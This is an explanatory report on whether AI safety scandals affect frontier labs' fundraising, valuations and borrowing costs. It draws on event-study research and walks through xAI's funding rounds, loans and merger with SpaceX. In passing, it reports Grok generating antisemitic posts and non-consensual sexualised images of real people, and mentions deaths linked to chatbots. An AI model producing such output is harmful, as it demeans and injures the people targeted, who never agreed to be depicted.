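# Whether safety scandals affect AI labs' fundraising and valuations

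## How a scandal could raise a lab's cost of capital

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, rely on investors and lenders for much of the enormous sums they spend on chips and data centres. Several have raised billions within months of a public safety failure, such as antisemitic and sexualised output from xAI's chatbot Grok, deaths that families link to chatbots, or resignations by safety researchers. A scandal could still raise a company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors and lenders to obtain their money, without preventing it from raising funds. Whether scandals have done so is hard to establish from record funding rounds, because they came during a boom that may have been too strong for them to stop.

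### Where the money comes from

In a private round, an unlisted lab sells new shares to chosen investors. The lab and the investors agree on what the company is worth before the investment (the pre-money valuation). Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, which is usually the figure in the news. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By the start of June, it had raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

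These headline figures multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though the newest shares usually have better terms. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the terms in legal filings to value 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value. The working-paper version found that 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return at the IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of shares on a stock exchange), 24% had given them a veto over an IPO at a low price, and 32% had ranked them ahead of all other investors. According to Ben Kuhn, the payments company Square's $6 billion valuation came from the price a Singaporean investor paid for specially protected shares, while employees held options on ordinary stock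 worth much less. An investor unnerved by a scandal can therefore accept the same headline price but ask for stronger protections, which would raise the lab's cost of capital in a way outsiders cannot see.

Staff and early investors also sell existing shares to one another and to new investors. These secondary sales bring the company no money, but they set share prices between funding rounds. In June, Fortune (2026) cited reports that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened in this market and that the company's finances were not as strong as Anthropic's. Weak demand alone does not show what caused it.

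Loans have the clearest price, an interest rate, although another party's credit often backs the borrower. In June 2026 lenders put up $35 billion for chips that Anthropic would use. Xu Chao's (许超) *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, citing the Financial Times, gives a rate of 5.75% on the senior debt and about 8.5% on some $4.4 billion of junior debt. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed all but the junior debt, so only the junior lenders were directly exposed to Anthropic's credit. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, had rated the company BB+, one notch below investment grade (EconoTimes, *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating*, 2026).

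In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone lined up a further $63 billion for Anthropic's chips (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). This time the junior debt reportedly offered more than 10%, a figure that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) took from a social media post. The rise could reflect the resignation in September of an Anthropic researcher who publicly warned about the industry, but it could also reflect higher interest rates and the larger amount of junior debt. The yield on ten-year US government debt rose from 4.75% to 5.29% in September alone (Damodaran, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*, 2026), and the planned junior slice had grown to $18 billion, about four times the size of the first.

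Some loan contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. Anthropic's $15 billion credit line charges 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if the company holds an A rating and 1.25 points at the lowest investment grade, according to Dong Jing (董静, 2026) in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”*. A scandal that lowered the rating from A to the lowest investment grade would add $75 million a year in interest on a fully drawn line, which is very little for a borrower of this size. Access to lenders matters more, because insurers and pension funds lend mainly to companies with investment-grade ratings. Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers for both companies were pressing to win such ratings quickly.

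After an IPO, the market reprices the company every trading day. Preparing for an IPO takes months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1, the US filing that contains the prospectus, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It sold the shares in November at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, went public in June at $135 a share, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, Ro (2026) recalls that many commentators called that price ridiculous.

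### What counts as a safety scandal

A safety scandal is a publicised event suggesting that a lab's products or practices are dangerous. The definition requires publicity because investors cannot react to something they have not heard about. AIAAIC, one of the main incident databases, similarly defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

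The events fall into three kinds, which give investors different information. Harmful output, such as Grok's, can drive away customers or bring in regulators. Deaths or injuries linked to a product lead to lawsuits, whose cost an analyst can at least try to estimate. Insiders' warnings mostly concern harm that has not happened yet. According to *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026), the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Because extinction would leave nobody to pay damages or collect dividends, it is not obvious how an investor should use that estimate.

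Many AI embarrassments are not safety scandals. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) cites a fall of more than $100 billion in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent, which coincided with criticism of the company's technical readiness in AI. Because that criticism concerned competence, the fall is little evidence of how investors respond to danger.

### Two routes to a lower value

The simplest model of a company's value treats it as a stream of cash that grows at a constant rate for ever. Let C be next year's cash flow, g its yearly growth, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which investors mark down future profits to reach a price today. The value is then C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on, a geometric series. As long as r is larger than g, it adds up to

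V = C/(r − g)

Suppose C is $10 billion, r is 12% and g is 7%. The company is worth $200 billion. A scandal could change that in several ways:

| Change | Value | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200.0bn | – |
| One-off cost of $1bn next year | $199.1bn | 0.4% |
| Cash flow 5% lower in every year | $190.0bn | 5% |
| Discount rate one point higher (13%) | $166.7bn | 17% |
| Growth one point lower for ever (6%) | $166.7bn | 17% |

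A scandal can lower a lab's valuation by reducing expected cash flow, through fines, lost customers and slower growth. It can also raise r, the return investors demand for holding the shares, even if they expect the same cash. A one-point rise in r lowers the valuation so much because it widens the gap between r and the growth rate, g, from five points to six. A one-point fall in g widens the gap just as much, so the cash-flow effect is milder only if the scandal doesn't slow growth.

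No lab fits the formula as it stands. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier (Damodaran 2026, *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*), and no company can keep growing that fast. Analysts therefore forecast the fast-growing years one by one and apply something like the formula to the years that follow. The valuation is still sensitive to r, because most of a young lab's value lies in distant years. When r rises from 12% to 13%, a dollar due next year loses less than 1% of its present value, while a dollar due in ten years loses 8.5%. In August investors were already pricing Anthropic on its forecast revenue for 2028, according to a report that Euronext carried. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes down to assuming perpetual growth of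 3% or 3.5%. He exaggerates, since at a discount rate of 12% that half-point changes the formula's result by 6%, but he is right that the result is sensitive to uncertain inputs.

Standard finance theory suggests that a scandal is more likely to affect a lab's valuation through its expected cash flows than through its cost of capital. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) explains that investors who own many companies can diversify away harm specific to one of them, so they should not require a higher return for bearing it. The required return should change only if the harm extends to other companies, for instance through regulation of the whole industry, or if enough investors refuse to hold the shares.

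Shen then tested whether US stocks that are more exposed to different kinds of AI-risk news earn different returns, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Of the four kinds that produced usable measures, only misinformation news was reliably linked to returns, and the peaks in that measure mostly reflected news about AI policy. This fits the theory but is weak evidence about scandals, because news of AI systems failing did not yield a usable measure and the study covers listed US companies in general, not AI labs in particular.

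A scandal could reduce Anthropic's cash flows by driving away customers. Khan (2026), in the Morningstar analyst's report *Chasing New Frontiers*, counts safety training among the company's main competitive advantages. According to Damodaran's reading of the prospectus, its five largest customers supply 25% of its revenue, an average of 5% each. If a customer of that size left permanently over a scandal and costs fell in proportion, the loss would match the 5% row of the table.

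### What owners lose when the price falls

A lower valuation increases dilution, the fall in existing owners' share of the company when it sells new shares. If a lab raises $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion, the new investors get 20/220 of the company, or 9.1%. At $180 billion, they get 20/200, or 10%. The lower valuation costs existing owners an extra 0.9% of the company, worth about $1.8 billion.

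A scandal can lower a lab's valuation in two ways, but only one raises its cost of capital in the strict sense. Suppose investors require a 12% return. If the scandal makes them expect less cash from the lab, the share price falls until the expected return is 12% again. The lab's owners are poorer, but new money costs the same rate as before. If investors instead start to require 13%, the cost of capital has risen. The valuation alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

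Dilution also depends on how much a lab raises relative to its valuation. Anthropic's owners gave up 6.7% of the company when it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion post-money valuation. Had the pre-money valuation been a tenth lower, they would have given up 7.4%. A lab with a very high valuation can therefore take a noticeable scandal discount in a single round with little extra dilution, but one that raises money every few months faces that extra dilution each time.

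### The missing comparison

A valuation can rise after a scandal and still be lower than it would have been without one. Anthropic's valuation rose 154%, from $380 billion to $965 billion, in under four months. If a hypothetical scandal between those two rounds had lowered the second valuation by a fifth, the valuation without it would have been about $1.2 trillion, but comparing the rounds would show only the rise.

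Comparing the lab with a similar one that had no scandal would help, but there are very few candidates, and their valuations were all rising together in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion round, while SpaceX's went from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion, partly because it absorbed xAI. Rivals are also poor controls because a scandal at one lab can send customers to the others or bring regulation on all of them.

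The size and timing of a funding round are, on their own, weak evidence of whether a scandal raised a lab's cost of capital. Investors may have agreed the price before the scandal broke and announced the deal afterwards. The amount depends on how much computing power the lab wants to buy as well as how much investors like the lab, and a very large sum can come on expensive terms, as the October chip loans did. Labs also announce the rounds they complete but seldom the ones investors turned down, so the known rounds are a biased sample. The fact that xAI raised money after Grok's failures therefore doesn't show whether those failures raised its cost of capital.

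### Event studies

Once a lab's shares trade publicly, researchers can make a more precise comparison, at least over a few days. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), the standard account, describes an event study as a way to measure a specific event's effect on a company's value using financial market data. The researcher first finds the day investors first learned the news, then examines a short window around it. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) recommends making this window as short as possible. Over a longer window, other news can also affect the share price.

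The next step is to estimate what the share would have done anyway. The most common method, according to EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies*, is the market model, which fits a straight line to the share's past returns and the market's. Whatever the line fails to predict on the day is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRm)

Here R is the share's actual return, Rm is the market's, β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell by close to 6%, in a sell-off that *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) links to the US elections two days earlier. Suppose a scandal had broken that morning at a lab with an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and its shares had dropped 10%. The market's fall alone would account for a 9% drop, so the abnormal return is −1%.

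More elaborate models of the expected return add little over short windows, and EventStudyTools' *Expected return models* recommends focusing on the statistical test instead. That test is difficult for AI labs. If a share's unexplained daily moves are typically around 3%, a single abnormal return has to reach about 6% to be distinguishable from noise, so a scandal that wiped $40 billion (4%) off a trillion-dollar company would go undetected. Researchers normally solve this by averaging over many events, but SpaceX has traded only since June 2026 and Anthropic only since November, which leaves few events to average. Scandals that emerge gradually, through rumours or a lawsuit everyone expects, also have no clear date to study. *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), which matched AI incidents to companies' securities filings, still listed linking such incidents to stock returns as future research.

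## What scandals have cost companies in other industries

Researchers can average over many scandals in other industries, which nobody can yet do for AI labs. Since the 1980s, finance researchers have used event studies to estimate the reputational penalty for misconduct, meaning the loss of company value beyond fines, damages and repair costs. They mostly find a large penalty when a company harms its counterparties, who deal with it by choice, such as customers, investors, lenders and employees, and little or no penalty when it harms third parties, who have no dealings with it.

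### Separating reputation from fines

Researchers can't observe a company's reputation directly, so they take the total fall in its value, subtract every cost they can quantify, and count the rest as the reputational penalty.

The fullest worked example is *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which covers all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. News of these cases usually came out in stages. A company admitted to irregularities, then faced an investigation, charges and often a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders). To measure the total loss, the paper subtracts the market's return from the share's return on each of those days, converts the difference into dollars using the company's market value the day before, and adds up the results. Shareholders lost 25% on average from the first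 announcement alone. Platinum Software's shares fell 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to restate its results.

The second step subtracts the fines and settlements that courts and regulators eventually imposed. This assumes that investors guessed those sums correctly on average when the news broke.

False accounts need a third step because they inflated the share price. Suppose a company reports assets of $110 million but has only $100 million, and investors value it at 1.5 times its reported assets, or $165 million. When the real figure comes out, its market value falls to $150 million even if investors trust the company as much as before, so the $15 million drop is a correction rather than a reputational loss. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction by multiplying each company's largest yearly write-off during the case by the usual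 ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

For the 384 companies with both share prices and accounting data, the sums were as follows:

| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total fall in market value | $152.5bn | 100% |
| Fines | $5.0bn | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | $8.6bn | 5.6% |
| Correction of the false accounts | $37.4bn | 24.5% |
| Remainder: reputational penalty | $101.5bn | 66.6% |

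The reputational penalty was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar that false accounts had added to a company's market value, the company lost that dollar, another $0.36 from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

The reputational penalty is what remains after subtracting the other estimated losses, so errors in those estimates change it. If the ratio used for the correction should have been 50% higher, the reputational penalty would still be more than five times the legal penalties. If the companies spent as much on their legal defence as they paid in fines and settlements, it would still be about 6.5 times. Investors may also have learned from the news that the business was weaker than they had thought, in ways that a write-off does not capture. The method would count that as lost reputation, and this error is harder to rule out. On the other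 hand, 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and the study omits whatever they lost after trading stopped. A few very large companies also pull up the totals, so the average loss was $397 million while the median was only $21 million.

The remainder also mixes lost cash flow with a higher cost of capital, and the two can't be separated using the share price alone. Karpoff and colleagues cite work by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009), who found both lower earnings and a higher cost of capital after other kinds of misconduct. In Karpoff and colleagues' own data, reputation made up a larger part of the loss at companies with more debt, a hint that financing became more expensive for them. So there is some evidence that scandals can raise the cost of capital in the strict sense, though it comes from companies accused of breaking the law.

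### Why the victim matters

In a 1993 paper, Karpoff and Lott studied 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. When the alleged victims were private parties, the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, according to the University of Washington, Karpoff's employer. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. The remaining 94.5% is not directly comparable with the two-thirds in the table, because the 2008 study was the first to deduct the correction for false accounts.

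The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of them with data on penalties. The summary gives an average share price fall of 0.62% and an average legal penalty of 2.26% of market value.

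Taken literally, these figures imply a reputational loss below zero. Investors may have expected some of the costs before the news came out, or a few small companies with heavy penalties may have pulled up the average. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell by less than in the older cases, and there was again no significant reputational penalty.

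Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim, so a comparison of cases under the same regulators is more convincing. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) made such a comparison in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, using British cases, most of them against financial companies. Between 2001 and early 2011, the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally disclosed an investigation only after it was over, announcing the misconduct and the penalty in a single statement. The event study therefore has one clear date for each case, and investors knew the size of the fine when they reacted.

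The researchers began with 341 such statements. They kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries, then removed cases where the news had leaked, where the compensation was unknown, or where something else had happened to the company. In 26 of the remaining 40, the company had harmed its own customers or investors. Abbey Life, part of Lloyds, for example, mis-sold mortgage endowment policies and had to pay £140 million in compensation. In the other 14, which include Royal Bank of Scotland's £750,000 fine for breaking money-laundering rules, the victims were third parties.

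| Average, as a share of market value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left after these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines, but their shares did not fall. The paper's best-known finding is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines. That ratio covers all 40 cases, and adding compensation to the fines would lower it to about five.

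The usual explanation is that people who do business with a company can change the terms on which they deal with it, while third parties can't because they have no such dealings. A customer who learns that an insurer mis-sold policies has reason to think she may be next, and she can leave or insist on a better price. If a bank has lax money-laundering checks, its customers still get the same current account as before.

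Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, is an extreme case. Karpoff pointed out in the University of Washington's article that even if half its restated profit for 2000 was bogus, the company still had a profitable core. That core depended on electricity buyers and sellers trusting Enron to honour its deals, and when they lost that trust, it failed along with the rest of the business.

Researchers have also checked whether customers leave after a scandal. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, found that reports of customers ending or suspending their dealings with a company often accompany criminal allegations. A later study, summarised in CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), compared 168 fraudulent companies with 168 similar ones. It examined whether large customers left after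 the fraud came to light, and whether the companies came to depend less on them for sales. These measures are more direct evidence of reputational damage than share prices, which require researchers to infer the damage from the part of a price fall that other losses don't explain.

The explanation also implies that companies have more to lose if their buyers must rely on trust because a contract can't cover everything they care about. In the study of false accounts, reputational damage made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research and development and at those with largely intangible assets, although both results were only marginally significant. AI labs spend heavily on research, and much of their value lies in models and expertise.

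### How far to trust the pattern

The British study has few cases, especially of harm to third parties. Its published statistics imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way on the +0.24%, so the data are compatible with a true loss of 2%. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant, but it shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.5 after controlling for company size, industry, the financial penalty and the 2007 financial crisis. Adding back nearly all the listed-company cases that had been filtered out, for a total of 80, halved the loss for harming customers or investors to 1.3%. Some of that drop is expected, since the extra cases have unclear dates or competing news. The pollution studies better support the claim that harm to third parties costs companies little, because they cover far more cases and the result held up on new data.

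Selection is probably a bigger problem, because all these studies start from companies that were caught or accused. In an average year, US authorities acted against only about 0.3% of listed companies over false accounts. If authorities pursue the worst offenders, the averages overstate what ordinary misconduct costs. Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases. De Batz and Kocenda (2020), who pooled event studies of financial crime, note that the evidence from individual studies is often mixed.

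AI scandals usually reach the public through journalists, bereaved families or departing staff, and many involve no proven breach of the law, which is a reason to expect smaller penalties than for fraud. The labs' size is another. In the British data, a company ten times larger suffered a penalty about 0.9 percentage points smaller, possibly because investors already knew more about it, though this result disappears in some versions of the analysis.

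### Data breaches, Uber and Facebook

Technology companies more often face scandals over data and conduct than over false financial statements. Kamiya and co-authors (2021) found a similar divide in cyberattacks on listed companies. When attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the attack. Other attacks had little effect on the share price. The companies were victims of a crime in both cases, so harm to customers seems to have made the difference.

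Uber's experience is closer to that of an AI lab, because it was a private company that needed a lot of money. In 2017 a former engineer described sexual harassment at the company, newspapers reported that it had used software to evade regulators, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned. That November, Uber admitted that it had concealed a data breach affecting 57 million people. Around the turn of the year, a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank bought Uber shares at two different prices. According to news reports at the time, the group paid existing shareholders about $8 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, roughly 30% below the previous valuation of about $68 billion. The group also invested $1.25 billion in Uber itself, buying new shares at the old valuation.

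Uber raised money only from the new shares. At a valuation of $68 billion, $1.25 billion bought 1.8% of the company, while at $48 billion it would have bought 2.6%. On paper, the scandals did not make Uber's new capital more expensive. But the same group made both purchases and presumably cared about the average price, which valued Uber at about $50 billion. In effect, the shareholders who sold cheaply helped Uber keep its headline valuation.

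The scandals were probably not the only reason for the 30% discount. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, London's transport authority had refused to renew its licence, and early shareholders had few other ways to sell their shares. Part of the gap may also reflect the weaker terms that old shares usually carry. For AI labs, too, a discount may appear in secondary sales while the price of a funding round stays the same.

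Facebook was already publicly traded when its best-known scandal broke in March 2018. Newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. Facebook's shares fell about 7% on the next trading day and about 18% within two weeks, partly because technology shares in general were falling. They were back at their earlier price by mid-May.

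Facebook recovered quickly, even though its users were counterparties and the theory predicts a lasting penalty for harming them. The users paid nothing, most of them stayed, and many had nowhere else to find their friends. The advertisers who supplied nearly all the revenue had not been harmed, and first-quarter revenue was 49% higher than a year earlier. This suggests that harming counterparties is costly mainly when they bring in money and can easily leave. The scandal may still have cost Facebook money. In July its shares fell 19% in a day after it forecast slower growth and higher costs, including some for security and privacy.

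### What this predicts for AI labs

The studies suggest that harmful output should usually have a small effect on a lab's value. The people a chatbot insults or depicts in sexualised images may not be customers of the company that built it. In that case, the lab's value should fall by roughly the fines and damages that investors expect. A larger fall would make sense if business customers or advertisers left to avoid the association, or if the output harmed the customers themselves, for example by leaking their data.

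Deaths linked to chatbots should cost AI companies more, since the victims are users. Karpoff and colleagues list product recalls and air disasters among the events for which earlier studies found important reputational losses, and both resemble a dangerous chatbot more than false accounts do. The penalty should be largest for a company that depends on consumers who can switch to a rival, and smaller for a lab that earns most of its money from businesses. If investors mark down both kinds of company by no more than the expected cost of the lawsuits, the counterparty theory's prediction is wrong.

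Insiders' warnings are the hardest to classify. A warning about human extinction should barely affect a lab's value unless it makes regulation more likely. Extinction would kill the lab's customers too, but they can't protect themselves by switching suppliers, so they have little reason to change the terms on which they buy. Employees are an exception, because a researcher who believes the warning can leave or ask for more pay. A warning that the lab has misled investors or customers about safety could do more damage, since it resembles the false-accounts cases, where the reputational penalty was largest.

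A penalty like the British one, 2.3% of market value, would be too small to detect in a single lab's share price, but a 38% fall, the average across the false-accounts cases, would be unmistakable.

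## xAI's fundraising after Grok's failures

xAI is the obvious first test of these predictions. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok produced a stream of antisemitic posts, and around the turn of the year it generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of the victims were third parties, so the studies predict only a small loss of value, and xAI's valuation did keep rising. But investors had committed much of the money before the scandal it supposedly survived. The largest known cheques also came from other companies run by xAI's owner, Elon Musk, or from companies that do business with it.

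| Date | Scandal | Financing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | – | $5bn of debt and $5bn of equity |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Reports that SpaceX has invested $2bn |
| September 2025 | – | Over $10bn at a $200bn valuation |
| November 2025 | – | Investors see terms for $15bn at $230bn |
| Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Sexualised images | xAI announces a $20bn round on 6 January |
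| February 2026 | – | SpaceX buys xAI at $250bn |
| March 2026 | – | SpaceX repays xAI's June 2025 debt |

### Before and after the antisemitic posts

Morgan Stanley began selling $5 billion of xAI debt on 2 June 2025 and asked for commitments by 17 June, according to Fortune (2025). Demand was weak. Tracy, Wang and Barbuscia reported orders for about 1.5 times the debt on offer, while similar junk deals (debt rated below investment grade) usually attract 2.5 to 3 times. xAI then raised the interest rate on most of the debt from 12% to 12.5%, offered the floating-rate part at 96 cents on the dollar and gave investors three more days, Bautzer reported. On 30 June Morgan Stanley announced that the debt sale and a separate $5 billion equity sale were complete, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025).

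On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved. Over the next few days it praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. xAI had raised its $10 billion just before these posts, so that round does not show how investors reacted to them.

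Sources disagree about when SpaceX invested its $2 billion. Quartz counts it as part of the June round, in which case SpaceX supplied 40% of the equity and probably agreed to do so before the posts. 9fin dates the investment to July. The date matters less than usual because Musk ran both companies and held about 85% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's investment is therefore weak evidence of other investors' willingness to fund xAI.

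The first reported price after the posts came in September, when xAI raised more than $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). This was well above the $113 billion at which xAI and the social network X had merged in March, but it only matched the top of the range reported before the scandal. In June, Tracy and colleagues had reported that xAI was discussing a round at more than $120 billion and that some investors already valued it as high as $200 billion. If the posts had cost xAI a tenth of its value, the September price without them would have been about $222 billion. Nobody was reported to be offering that much in June, but three more months of the AI boom could easily have raised the price that far.

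Comparing xAI's valuation with its rivals' doesn't show whether Grok's failures hurt its fundraising. Between March and the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion and Anthropic's from $61.5 billion to about $350 billion. xAI's roughly doubled, to the $230 billion under discussion in November. That was a larger percentage increase than OpenAI's and a far smaller one than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster.

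The September investors also had a stake in xAI's success. Bloomberg named the investment firm Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding. The Qatari fund and the prince had both backed Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, so they already owned part of xAI. When existing shareholders invest at a higher price, they raise the paper value of the shares they already hold. They may also be protecting those shares if the company would otherwise run short of cash.

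### The round announced during the image scandal

The $20 billion round looks like the strongest evidence that investors did not care about the image scandal. xAI announced it on 6 January 2026, at the height of the scandal, after aiming to raise $15 billion. *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) discussed the funding and the scandal together. On the day of the announcement, Fortune published an interview with Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She said Grok kept producing increasingly explicit images of her after she objected.

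Investors had set the price well before the flood of images began in late December. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they had seen the terms on 18 November: $15 billion of new equity at a $230 billion valuation. Musk had called a similar report "false" the week before. The valuation was still $230 billion in January. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported that the round had been in the works for months. The flood of images overlapped with the fundraising for about two weeks, over the holidays, and California's attorney general opened an investigation only after the announcement.

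The extra $5 billion would be better evidence if we knew investors added it after the images spread, but xAI (2026) did not say when they added it or separate debt from equity.

SpaceX's IPO filing allows a rough check on whether xAI received $20 billion for new shares in January, because its accounts combine the two companies even for earlier periods. Including preferred stock, the group's equity rose only from $41.3 billion at the end of December to $41.6 billion at the end of March. The group's operating loss and the cost of retiring old debt reduced equity by $3.5 billion that quarter, and interest reduced it somewhat further. New shares therefore probably brought in only about $4 billion, unless the group also spent billions buying back stock that quarter.

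The group sold $17.9 billion of preferred stock in 2025. Adding the $4 billion brings the total to about $22 billion, but xAI's reported equity rounds from June to January add up to about $33 billion, even without SpaceX's $2 billion. Either the $20 billion headline sum included money that had been arriving since September, or a large part of it was debt. Bloomberg later described it all as new equity, which is difficult to reconcile with these accounts. Either way, investors paid in only about a fifth of the $20 billion as new equity after New Year.

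Within weeks of Grok's antisemitic posts, Valor was talking to lenders about $12 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, according to 9fin. The plan grew to about $20 billion, with $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion of equity, according to *xAI*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. xAI completed one chip deal in November and another in January, in which it sold the equipment and leased it back. Accountants treat this kind of deal as a loan, and xAI owed $9.0 billion on the two by the end of March.

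### The merger price

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, four weeks after xAI announced the round. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. xAI's value appeared to rise 9% during a month when regulators were opening investigations into the images.

Musk was on both sides of that deal, and no cash changed hands. The price mainly determined how xAI's and SpaceX's shareholders would divide the combined company, and xAI's shareholders got 20%. If xAI was really worth $200 billion, they would have received 20% of a company worth $1.2 trillion, or $240 billion, and the extra $40 billion would have come from SpaceX's other owners. A scandal could have lowered xAI's true value to $200 billion without changing the announced price.

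Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) lists xAI's problems as heavy debt, well-funded rivals, scant revenue and growing regulatory scrutiny after the images. The scandal may have made a sale more attractive, but xAI's spending is enough to explain the sale. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business (xAI and X) invested $7.7 billion in equipment and buildings and lost another $0.6 billion before depreciation and share-based pay. At that rate, $20 billion would last about seven months.

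### What lenders charged

xAI's loans give a better measure of its cost of capital than these valuations. SOFR, in the table, is a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing.

| Borrower and date | Loan | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $4bn credit line, unsecured | SOFR + 1 point |
| SpaceX, February 2025 | $1.5bn credit line, unsecured | SOFR + 0.75 to 1.25 |
| X, February 2025 | $4.7bn loan, secured | 9.5% |
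| xAI, June 2025 | $1bn loan, secured | SOFR + 7.25 |
| xAI, June 2025 | $4bn of notes and loans, secured | 12.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $15bn credit line | 0.75 to 1.25 above benchmark, if investment grade |
| SpaceX with xAI, March 2026 | $20bn bridge loan, unsecured | SOFR + 0.75 to 1.75 |

OpenAI's rate was about 6% at the time, according to CNBC, so xAI paid roughly twice as much. The average junk bond yielded 7.6% in June 2025, almost five points less than xAI's notes. xAI pledged assets for its loans and OpenAI pledged none, so a lack of collateral can't explain xAI's higher rate.

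Part of the gap comes from the type of loan. Banks offer large companies cheap credit lines, which often go unused, partly to win more lucrative work such as running an IPO. Funds that buy junk debt earn only the interest. Nine banks provided OpenAI's credit line. Several of them also backed a $2.5 billion line for Anthropic in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). xAI itself had a $250 million credit line at about 0.4 percentage points above SOFR, because it could borrow no more than the value of the securities it had deposited. So collateral does matter when a lender can sell it easily, but data-centre equipment loses value every year and is much poorer security.

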